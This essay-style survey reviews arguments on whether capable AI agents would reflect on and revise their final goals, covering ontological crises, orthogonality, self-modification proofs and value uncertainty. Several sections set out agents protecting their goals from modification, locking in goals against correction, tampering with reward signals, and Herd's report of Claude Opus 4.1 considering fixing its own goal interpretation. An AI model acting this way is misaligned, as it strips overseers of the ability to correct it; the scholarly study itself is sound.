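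Petersen applies the same reasoning to the machine's designers. They gave the machine its goal, just as it gives its successors theirs, so finding out what they wanted is part of finding out what it wants. Presumably, they wanted clips that hold paper. But one of them might have been a mad scientist who wanted to turn everything into paperclips as revenge on a former boss. Petersen replies that her goals are linked to other people's in the same way, and that the machine will find no sharp line between hers and theirs. It will therefore look for the goal that fits best with everyone's goals, and he thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

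### Caligula again

Gibbard's Caligula is also a test case for these later steps. His goal is underspecified too, since "maximise suffering" leaves open whether grief or the pain of insects counts. Suppose he settles these questions by coherence reasoning and also comes to believe that no deep line separates him from anyone else. He could conclude that his own pain is as good as other people's. This would make him impartial about who suffers, but it wouldn't give him any reason to want what his victims want. He would have such a reason only if he gave weight to their goals, and whether he must do so is what is in dispute.

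An agent also has less reason to adopt its designers' goal than to want successors that share its own. Successors that share its goal will help to achieve it, but adopting a predecessor's goal helps only if the two goals already agree. For example, a woman might learn that her parents had her because they wanted someone to take over the farm. This could teach her a lot about why she exists, but she can still choose a different career.

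Petersen could answer that the woman already has other plans, whereas the machine is still finding out what its goal is. Its designers' wishes would then be an obvious place to look. This answer works if the machine understands its goal as "make what they meant by 'paperclip'". But if a detector's output defines the goal, as with the smiley-face AI, the machine can learn little about it from its designers' wishes.

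Petersen also recognises that some goals may not need to be learned. A programmer might specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, each to a precise tolerance, without specifying how to make one. Petersen is somewhat inclined to think a superintelligence couldn't have such a simple goal, perhaps because an agent's goals depend partly on its means of pursuing them, and a superintelligence has a vast range of means. But he says that if it could, "we would still be in serious trouble".

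He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. Each step seems plausible to him, but they all have to be true. For comparison, six independent claims, each 82% likely, have about a 30% chance of all being true. The step back to the designers looks less likely than 82%, so even 30% may be too high. But his first step doesn't depend on the later ones. An agent with an abstract goal needs some way to settle what the goal covers, whether or not the result is ethical.

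### When a goal refers to something that isn't there

An agent that learns enough about the world may find that its goal refers to things that don't exist. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. He gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent has learned classical physics, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then switches to a quantum model that may not contain atoms at all, and its goal no longer assigns a value to anything in the model.

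Engineers who know quantum mechanics still read thermometers, so this agent could probably find a good substitute for its old concept. An agent whose goal was to store as much phlogiston as possible would find this harder. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought phlogiston was a substance that escaped from burning things, and nothing in modern chemistry plays quite the same role.

De Blanc also works through a smaller case, in which an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. Most people would say it should still go to the right end, but its utility function covers only the four places in the old model.

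His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. If φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t, the value of s is

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find φ, a program searches for the translation that makes the two models' predictions match most closely. If we start in the new model, translate into the old one, predict the result of a move there and translate back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. The program starts with a random translation and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the mismatch. The table shows the best result of ten runs. Its last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third place from the left.

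| Place in new corridor | Matching place in old corridor | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the third place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants the right end. After the translation, the agent that wanted the third place values the fourth place most and the third about half as much. The program uses only how the places connect and what the agent sees there, not their labels, so the goal isn't carried over to the new third place just because it has the same label. A different translation method could have given a different answer, and the old goal doesn't determine which method to use.

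De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and would take far too much computation for large ones. He also considers defining the goal only in terms of what the agent senses, since its senses stay the same when its model changes. This avoids the crisis, but he rejects it because people want an agent to change the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with the signal.

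This is perhaps the best case for thinking that a competent agent must work on its own goals, because an agent in an ontological crisis can't plan until it has done something about its goal. But the agent doesn't have to be uncertain about its goal. De Blanc expects that, before switching the agent on, the programmer would translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. The agent would then have a complete goal from the start and never notice a problem. An agent without such help could pick a translation more or less at random, as Shovelain's paperclip maximiser could when it had to count clips in superposition.

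### Following subgoals upwards

Agents built on language models may have a more practical reason to examine their goals. Developers train them to break long tasks into subgoals and to remember what each subgoal is for. The agent organising the river-restoration conference might ask why it is phoning the university, and answer that it needs a hall for the conference, which a client asked it to organise. If it then asks why it does what clients ask, it has no further instruction to consult.

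Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expect capable agents to reach that last question sooner or later. Checking the purpose of a subgoal is useful, since an agent that forgets why it wanted a hall may book one without a projector. Training encourages this habit without teaching the agent where to stop. The client's request differs from the agent's own subgoals mainly in being labelled the top goal. It is hardly the agent's deepest goal, because the agent will drop it when another client arrives.

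The deepest goals of such an agent are hard to identify because no programmer wrote them down. They are implicit in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers disagree about how to describe them. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network ignored it and headed for the corner. A network that sought the corner would have behaved much the same during training as one that sought the cheese.

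A language-model agent faces a similar ambiguity when it considers itself. It could conclude that it wants to help people, that it just continues whatever text is in front of it, or that it wants interesting problems and clients happen to supply them. Each conclusion might fit everything it has done so far. Developers often give a model written principles, but these leave gaps. For example, "always be honest" doesn't settle whether white lies or misleading true statements are allowed.

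The main objection to this argument is that questioning a goal doesn't help to achieve it. A robot that has to fetch coffee won't fetch more by wondering whether it really wants coffee, and if it decides it wants something else, it won't fetch any. Defenders accept this for goals the agent already understands. They reply that misunderstanding a goal is a serious obstacle to achieving it, and that an agent can hardly avoid misunderstanding goals that exist only as patterns in its weights.

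This reply is right about subgoals and clients' requests, but it is less clear what "misunderstanding" means for a top-level goal. Suppose an agent believes that it wants clients to get what they want, but training has given it a stronger inclination to finish quickly. If it discovers this and starts acting on the inclination, it will satisfy the inclination better and serve its clients worse. An agent that cared only about its clients would have no reason to make that change, and one driven only by the inclination wouldn't need to know about it. The discovery matters most to an agent that acts on its beliefs about its own goals and also tries to keep those beliefs accurate. Language-model agents may well be like this, since they reason in words and developers train them to correct their mistakes, but another competent agent could work differently.

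Training might also discourage such questions. An agent that gets distracted in the middle of a long task usually fails and gets a lower reward. But this pressure fades once the agent stops getting distracted, so training may make the habit of staying on task only as strong as the training tasks required. The same tasks also reward the agent for thinking carefully about what its instructions mean. Developers could train the agent to avoid thinking about its top-level goals, or monitor its written reasoning for such thoughts. But the agent would then have to reason well about every mind and program except itself, which may be hard to sustain.

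An agent could also examine its goals and keep them. People can wonder why they get thirsty without becoming less thirsty, and training may have made an agent's tendency to follow instructions nearly as hard to change. There is little direct evidence either way, because the early experiments tested only whether models would return from a subgoal to its parent goal when they should.

### Several values, or doubt about them?

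Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that uncertainty about values would arise in trained systems by default. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, he argues that a learning system acquires a range of values rather than one fixed goal. How much each value influences the system depends on the situation and shifts as the system encounters new situations.

Pope expects these values to be a poor guide in some new situations, which would give the system a reason to look for a new value. His example is a person with ordinary values like "don't steal" and "be nice" who has to decide which charity to support. They might try utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most welfare. It gives clear advice about charities, but it also has implications for stealing and killing, where the older values already gave good guidance. So the person searches for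 cases where utilitarianism conflicts with the older values. When they find one, they can modify utilitarianism, restrict where it applies or give it up. They might end up with a rule-based version. Pope thinks people do this when they do moral philosophy, and that any system capable of having values is likely to do something similar.

The opposing view is that developers would have to build this in on purpose. A standard planning agent that learns from reward can be uncertain about what will happen in a new situation, but it simply applies its existing values to the result, without doubting them. People might think it has extended those values badly, but the agent has no standard for judging that it has. On this view, moral reasoning seems natural to us, as vision does, because evolution shaped it extensively, including by giving us instincts for following norms and for pushing back against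 them. Pope doubts that evolution had much to do with it, and asks how this style of moral philosophy would have helped our ancestors.

A system can have several values without being uncertain about them, like Dana, who cares about both welfare and rights. Suppose a robot learns in a warehouse to move fast and to avoid bumping into people, then starts work in a hospital, where it has no experience of patients on crutches. If it adds up its usual scores for speed and safety and acts on the total, it has no more doubt about its values than the agent that was certain of U3. It is uncertain about its values if it instead accepts that the scores might be wrong in hospitals and looks for something that would correct them.

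Pope's account includes a process for finding and resolving conflicts, so it describes more than a mixture of values. But he needs to show that ordinary training would produce this process. Two values can conflict without the system treating the conflict as a problem to solve, because the stronger value can simply determine what the system does. Training could reward a system for noticing such conflicts if the system often met new situations and did badly when it extended its old values carelessly. However, the reward defines what counts as doing badly, so the system might learn to work out what earns reward in new situations without ever doubting what it values.

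### Doubt about valuations in people

People sometimes doubt their own valuations, and psychologists have studied whether these doubts are accurate and useful. Some of the best-known experiments suggest that people know little about what they prefer. In the first experiment on "choice blindness", participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and some participants explained their "choice" by features that only the rejected face had. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people in such studies even come to like the rejected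 option more.

Later work suggests that people are less ignorant of their own preferences. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed the change in nearly 41% of these trials. But when the researchers told participants that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3% of trials.

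Some people also seem to notice a swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured people's pupils while they looked at a picture they had supposedly chosen. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened after swaps whether or not the participant reported anything. Some participants later admitted noticing swaps they hadn't mentioned. A few of the comparisons involved very few people (11 in one case), but the results suggest that earlier studies overstated how often people fail to notice a swap.

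Confidence ratings are a more direct way to study doubt. Fleming and De Martino, in *Metacognition and Confidence in Value-Based Choice*, describe an experiment in which people chose between pairs of snacks and then rated their confidence in each choice. There is no correct snack, so researchers usually check whether a choice agrees with the value the person separately put on each option. By that standard, people's confidence ratings are informative, though some people's are much more accurate than others'. *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making* looked separately at how sure people were about the pleasure of eating a snack and about its nutrition. Certainty about pleasure was more closely related to their choices, which suggests that doubts matter more to a choice when they concern something the person cares about more.

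People also act on these doubts. In *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* (Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2017), participants who had been unsure of a choice were more likely to change their minds when they faced it again. The effect was strongest in people whose confidence ratings were most accurate. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* (Boldt, Blundell and De Martino, 2019) found that people choosing among several options with unknown payoffs tried more of them when they were less sure what each was worth. That is a sensible way to learn, but these participants were unsure what the options would pay, which is ordinary uncertainty about facts.

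So an agent's doubt about its own valuations probably helps when it is accurate, because the agent then reconsiders the choices that most need it. But the evidence is limited. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* notes that research on how well people judge their own decisions has almost entirely used questions with correct answers. The snack studies measure people against their own stated valuations, so they can show that doubt makes people more consistent but not that it gives them better values.

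Doubt can also make people easier to influence. Bulley et al. (2022) asked people to choose between rewards that would arrive at different times. Participants were less confident when they valued the options similarly, and when their choice fitted poorly with how they had valued each reward separately. They were more likely to change their minds about these uncertain choices, and the researchers could more easily push them towards the later reward. Whether that push improved their decisions depends on how much they should care about the future.

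## Would an agent that reflects on its final goals revise them?

People sometimes examine what they live for and change it. Many writers on AI risk expect that a capable AI would nearly always keep its final goals, however closely it examined them. This prediction combines a claim about which goals an intelligent agent can have with a claim about what it would do if it could change its goals.

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence could care only about counting grains of sand. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

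This is a claim about what is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some versions of the orthogonality thesis read more naturally as a claim about likelihood, namely that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any goal. Neither version settles whether the sand-counter would keep counting sand after thinking about why it does so.

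### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose a machine that wants paperclips could rewrite itself to want staples. It expects to make a million paperclips if it stays as it is and none if it changes. It still wants paperclips when it makes the decision, so it compares the two futures by their number of paperclips and keeps its goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom counts goal preservation among the instrumental goals that nearly any intelligent agent would share.

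An agent can protect its goal and still work out what the goal is. In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro expected self-improving systems to start by clarifying their goals. If a chess program's owners also want it to play checkers, it has to decide how much each game matters before it can choose what to do next.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. First, it may need others to trust it. An agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets others verify this, can make deals that an opportunist can't. Second, others may care what its goals are, which gives it a reason to change them, either to please those others or to frustrate them. Third, it may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Fourth, part of its utility function may take more resources to store than it is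 likely to be worth. In all four cases, the agent uses its present goals to decide whether to make the change.

### A proof and its assumptions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. Their agent can change its own utility function at any step. It chooses whatever maximises the expected value of

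u(h₁) + γ u(h₂) + γ² u(h₃) + …,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are everything that has happened up to each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The result depends on which utility function u stands for, and on how the agent predicts its own later actions.

In one example, an agent has to play chess by typing its moves. It finds a bug that lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it now wins 80% of its games, a win is worth 1, and after the change it would play carelessly and win none. The table shows the value per game for three kinds of agent.

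| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Use the bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, expecting to play as before | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic | By its present function, expecting to play as the new one directs | 0.8 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug and may afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent sees no difference between using the bug and leaving it alone, and could ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves the bug alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will choose the best actions by its original utility function in any situation it reaches. It may rewrite its code to run faster, but it won't make changes that serve its original goal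 less well. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues extended the result to agents that may also make changes they expect to be neutral.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do and never miscalculates. It also assumes that neither the agent's observations nor its utility depend on the changes themselves. This second assumption excludes all of Bostrom's exceptions, because nobody in the model can see the agent's goals and react to them, the agent can't have preferences about its own goals, and storing them uses no resources. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent judges the future by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption makes it nearly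 a tautology that the agent does well by that function.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to judge the future in this way. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in painting the wall. On their view, she has never been irrational, because she worked towards her goal while she had it. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that an agent makes a mistake by giving one up.

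A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. This seems right for any agent that chooses plans by their predicted effect on the wall, since a half-painted wall is a bad result even if nobody will mind it tomorrow. Southan and colleagues could answer that a rational agent need not choose plans that way. Another commenter observed that an agent that scores each moment by the goal it has at the time would want to switch to a very easy goal at once. That agent would revise its goal because an easier one scores higher, not because it had thought of a better one.

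### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask why a highly intelligent agent wouldn't question its own goal. They reduce the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, a greater degree of the broad ability people have. The premise about goals is true of instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

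Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a merely instrumental AI would be like the soldier, and an AI able to threaten humanity would have to be more like the general.

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it would win more often if it killed everyone. Since this reasoning already goes far beyond Go, Müller and Cannon ask why the program couldn't also think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some goals are better than others. Assuming its reasoning would stop before then seems arbitrary to them.

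A defender of the standard argument could say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon object to all four because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström responds to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

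Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it is better than people at almost every kind of thinking. He also agrees that it would act on any new goal, since an AI's goal is just what it acts to achieve.

He is less sure whether it would choose to reflect on its final goals. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is much of what intelligence is for. People sometimes find it useful to step back and consider their lives as a whole, and they seem to do this more than other animals. Extrapolating "wildly", as he puts it, he suggests that a superintelligence might do it even more. But he considers the question open and thinks the answer may depend on the AI's design.

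Häggström disagrees with Müller and Cannon mainly about whether an agent would revise its final goals. He imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard of "better". Since it still has its original goal, it asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always the one it has.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine which did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

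He does allow for unusual cases. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. A perfectly single-minded agent can therefore change its final goal without concluding that the new one is better.

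Müller and Cannon's example of human beings shows that general intelligence is compatible with revising one's goals. They need the stronger claim that general intelligence leads to such revision, and the human example supports this only if people revise their goals because they are intelligent.

### Considering a claim and accepting it

Häggström also explains why the Go program might stop where it does. An agent may be able to consider a claim without accepting it. A superintelligence can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe that claim. Similarly, the program can consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means what the program cares about, and killing everyone wouldn't make it lose any games, the claim is false, and the program rejects it because it reasons well.

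Häggström suggests that people's readiness to change their goals reflects confusion and needn't be a sign of superior intelligence. In his account, people can't see clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try one aim after another and are easily influenced by others. He says the nearest human equivalent to an AI's dedication to its final goal may be a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. Bostrom similarly thinks that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

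If Häggström is right that poor self-knowledge makes people flexible, it could do the same to an AI. His paperclip maximiser is rigid partly because it knows exactly what it wants, and it could be just as intelligent without knowing this. A language-model agent's goals are implicit in its weights, and Blandfort and Pawar found that such models are bad at predicting even their own behaviour. Such an agent might therefore try out different accounts of what it wants, as people do.

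### Would moral facts make a difference?

Müller and Cannon could object that "killing all humans has negative utility" was not meant to describe the program's own preferences. Häggström asks what else it could mean. It might mean that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, or that it reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering. The program could easily discover that either is true, but it would still need a reason to care about that.

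An agent might revise its final goals if moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is correct. Häggström argues that this would also require that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth (he calls this moral cognitivism) and that learning it compels the agent to act on it (moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each of the three claims, and he is sceptical that all of them hold.

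However, he concedes that if the Tall Order holds, most of his reply fails. A paperclip maximiser that understood ethics would then give up paperclips. His answer to Lindenfors also becomes circular, because it assumes part of what he set out to defend, that an intelligent agent can have paperclips as a stable final goal.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them. An agent might be superb at prediction and planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. It might also have other desires strong enough to override the moral motivation. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise argues that people who rely on realism and internalism to conclude that a superintelligence would be moral misunderstand what internalism implies.

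Some versions of internalism hold only that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it, and other motives can outweigh that one. If the Go program gives that motive a weight of 10 and winning a weight of 100, it will still kill everyone. The program might also know which acts are wrong in the way an atheist knows which acts are sins, without making moral judgements of its own. Only a version of internalism in which moral knowledge always overrides other motives would force it to change.

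Müller and Cannon reply that anyone whose argument relies on moral insight without moral motivation has to defend that possibility, which philosophers have disputed since Kant and Hume. This is fair, but they rely on a disputed claim too, because their agent would improve its goals only if it could discover which goals are better and that discovery motivated it to adopt them.

Even a morality that nobody could resist might not protect people. Häggström notes that if it required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong reason to turn all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently by comparison. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

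An agent may already want to do what it ought to do without being sure what that is. Alice, who wondered whether she could buy a meal out instead of bed nets, cared about her obligations before she knew what they were. If there are moral facts, learning them would therefore change what she pursues, whether or not internalism is true.

### Goals that shift as intelligence grows

Omohundro's and Häggström's arguments apply most clearly to an agent that starts with one well-defined goal. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think real systems will start that way. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, in the online supplement to their book, compares an AI's developers to evolution. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but when people reflect on what to become, they use the values they already have, such as love for a few children, and don't conclude that they should spend all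 their time at sperm and egg donor clinics.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to reflect in the same way and to end up with goals its makers never intended. For example, it may begin with an impulse to explore, like human curiosity. If it doesn't like that impulse, it may replace it with explicit calculations of what new information is worth. Eventually its goals stop changing. If it then wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will see what this goal leads to and find nothing wrong with it. An AI has a reason to correct bad predictions, because they get in the way of almost any goal, but it has no similar reason to correct a strange goal.

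The AI researcher Jessica Taylor doubts that an agent's values can be separated from its intelligence. Her *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) rejects the strong form of orthogonality, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes as the claim that building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing that goal. It also rejects the opposite idea, that all final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

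One of her arguments is about ontological crises. She finds known solutions, such as de Blanc's, unsatisfying and thinks that carrying old values over to a new model of the world may distort them. For example, "paperclip" is a natural concept for a mind of roughly human intelligence but may be awkward for one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

Taylor also observes that people who have thought longer about certain questions are more likely to accept some surprising answers, such as that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious. They have noticed that two cases are alike and adjusted their values to treat them alike. She finds it hard to describe this as learning more facts while keeping the same utility function.

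Taylor adds that an agent's choices aren't enough to separate its beliefs from its values. The walker introduced earlier put the chance of rain at 0.6 and, under her first utility function, rated taking the umbrella at 5 and leaving it at 4. Suppose another walker puts the chance at 0.75 but gives every rainy outcome half as much utility. She rates taking the umbrella at 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.125 and leaving it at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The ratio is still five to four, and the two walkers will make the same choice in any such decision about the rain. Intelligence clearly changes beliefs, so Taylor doubts that it could leave values unchanged. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, since an agent might still keep its beliefs and values separate internally.

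Her best model of limited reasoning is an algorithm called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Two versions of the algorithm can end up with different probabilities for statements that no proof can settle, but each version still adjusts those probabilities to fit its other beliefs. If some of the statements were about how good outcomes are, it would adjust its values in the same way.

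This is compatible with what Everitt and colleagues proved. Their agent never changes its goal because it has foreseen every consequence of every change. An agent that hasn't finished thinking can't foresee where its thinking will lead, so its values may shift even if it never chooses to replace them. It is unclear whether such a shift always counts as a change of values. The arborist who worked out how she wanted to divide an orange changed her valuations without changing what she cared about, and some of Taylor's examples look similar.

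Taylor's "very" rough guess is that intelligence and values are only about three degrees apart, meaning that intelligence strongly influences values, though she admits that it's unclear what this number measures. Wei Dai commented that aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever unless all superintelligences end up with the same values. Häggström considers a similar possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong: an AI's changing goal might have a moderate number of possible end points. Developers would then have to start the AI with a goal that leads to a good one. In contrast, orthogonality suggests that the goal could end up almost anywhere, and the Tall Order suggests a single end point.

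### An agent that is unsure of its final goal

In the argument for goal preservation, the agent knows its final goal. If it doesn't, the same reasoning leads to a different result. Suppose again that act A is worth 10 for paperclips and nothing for human flourishing, and act B the reverse. Overnight, a process will leave an agent wanting only paperclips, with probability 0.6, or only flourishing, with probability 0.4. If the agent lets the process run, tomorrow it will choose the act that suits its new goal. It can instead stop the process today and choose by its present values. The table shows what each option is worth to three agents.

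| Agent | Let the process run | Stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain that it wants only paperclips | 6 | 10 |
| Certain that it wants both, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 60% sure that it wants paperclips, and expects the process to reveal its true goal | 10 | 6 |

The first two agents should stop the process, because it may turn them into something they don't want to be. Everitt and colleagues warn designers that if learning works by changing an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The uncertain agent should let the process run, because for this agent it is like reading the note in the safe. Stopping it would mean acting on a guess that has a 40% chance of being wrong.

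This agent still has reason to protect its way of finding out what the note says. It accepts changes that help it learn this but resists changes that would make it follow something else. Suppose someone offers to reprogram it to adopt whichever goal the next passer-by suggests. If a passer-by would agree with the note half the time, the offer is worth 5 by the agent's present standard, compared with 10 for reading the note, so it should refuse. If bad handwriting would make the agent misread the note one time in five, reading it is worth only 8, and the agent should welcome a pair of glasses.

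By Häggström's reasoning, this agent's final goal never changes, because its goal was always "do what the note says". That description is reasonable, but it makes the agent sound more rigid than it is. Evidence about what the note says can move it from planning a paperclip factory to planning hospitals. However, it won't be open to people who want to correct the rule that it should do what the note says, which is Yudkowsky's worry about machines that learn human values.

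An agent might also be unsure whether its goal is what the note says, what Maria wants, or what it would conclude after years of thought. It then has reason to avoid any change that would leave it unable to consult one of these sources. If it uses coherence reasoning, as Petersen proposes, it has no single rule to defend, so the argument for goal preservation would predict much less about what it would protect.

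In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd suggests that reflection could end this openness in a "phase shift", like a liquid becoming solid. An agent built on a language model at first adopts whatever goals its users suggest, but then realises that its goals compete. For example, an agent that wants unlimited paperclips and unlimited stamps has to decide how much effort to give each. The agent also realises that one goal may later displace another without its having chosen this. If it cares about any of its goals, it now has a reason to rank them and make its future self keep to the ranking.

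Herd once hoped that this would lock in the goals developers had given the agent while it was still less capable than people. Herd now thinks that is unlikely to happen by default, because an agent would want to be sure it had the right priorities before making them permanent. It would first examine its top-level goals and perhaps reinterpret them. In a single conversation during Herd's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 thought of preventing its future self from changing its interpretation of its goals, which is far from actually doing so.

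An uncertain agent could have good reason to do what Herd describes. Suppose pursuing its true goal is worth 10, pursuing a wrong one is worth nothing, and its best guess about its goal has probability p of being right. Fixing that guess now has an expected value of 10p. If the agent stays open, it will eventually learn its true goal, unless an accident or a manipulative user first leaves it with a worthless one. If the chance of that is c, staying open is worth 10(1 − c), which is better only if c is below 1 − p. An agent that is 60% confident in its guess should therefore accept up to a 40% risk of corruption to go on learning, while one that is 99% confident should accept no more than 1%.

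So the same agent could at first protect its ability to revise its goal and later block further changes, without becoming any less rational. Its decision depends on its own estimate of p, which may be far too high. If an agent is right only 60% of the time when it feels 99% sure, it will lock in its goal while it still has a lot to learn.

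## Does skill at reasoning about facts carry over to reasoning about values?

An agent that is wrongly 99% sure of its goal may lock that goal in too soon. If it were that overconfident about the weather, it would soon find out by comparing its forecasts with the actual weather, but it has no similar record for checking its judgements about what it ought to value. It may therefore judge values well only if the skill it gains on questions with checkable answers carries over to questions without them.

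### Philosophy without a laboratory

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that philosophy mostly doesn't require experiments. An AI could work on whether killing is worse than letting die just by thinking, without the wait for patient results that testing a drug involves. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this doesn't show AIs can do philosophy well, but suggests that progress would be quick if they can.

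The main argument is an analogy with people. We are confident that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with the appearance of great age, though no observation could rule this out. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for getting such questions right, and they gained a general ability to reason as a by-product. Bentham's Bulldog infers that engineers could probably reproduce whatever makes people capable of philosophy, especially since they would be aiming for something close to it.

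Perhaps people know about morality only because moral facts are facts about what people would value after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would make an AI's task easier, since it could study what people would value. Such evidence helps an AI that wants to learn about human values, but an agent that is unsure of its own values can use it only if those values depend on ours in some way.

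Another objection is that an AI may be unable to see why pain is bad if it has never felt pain. Bentham's Bulldog points out that current models have learned from human writing and already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. If moral insight does require consciousness, people could try to build conscious AIs.

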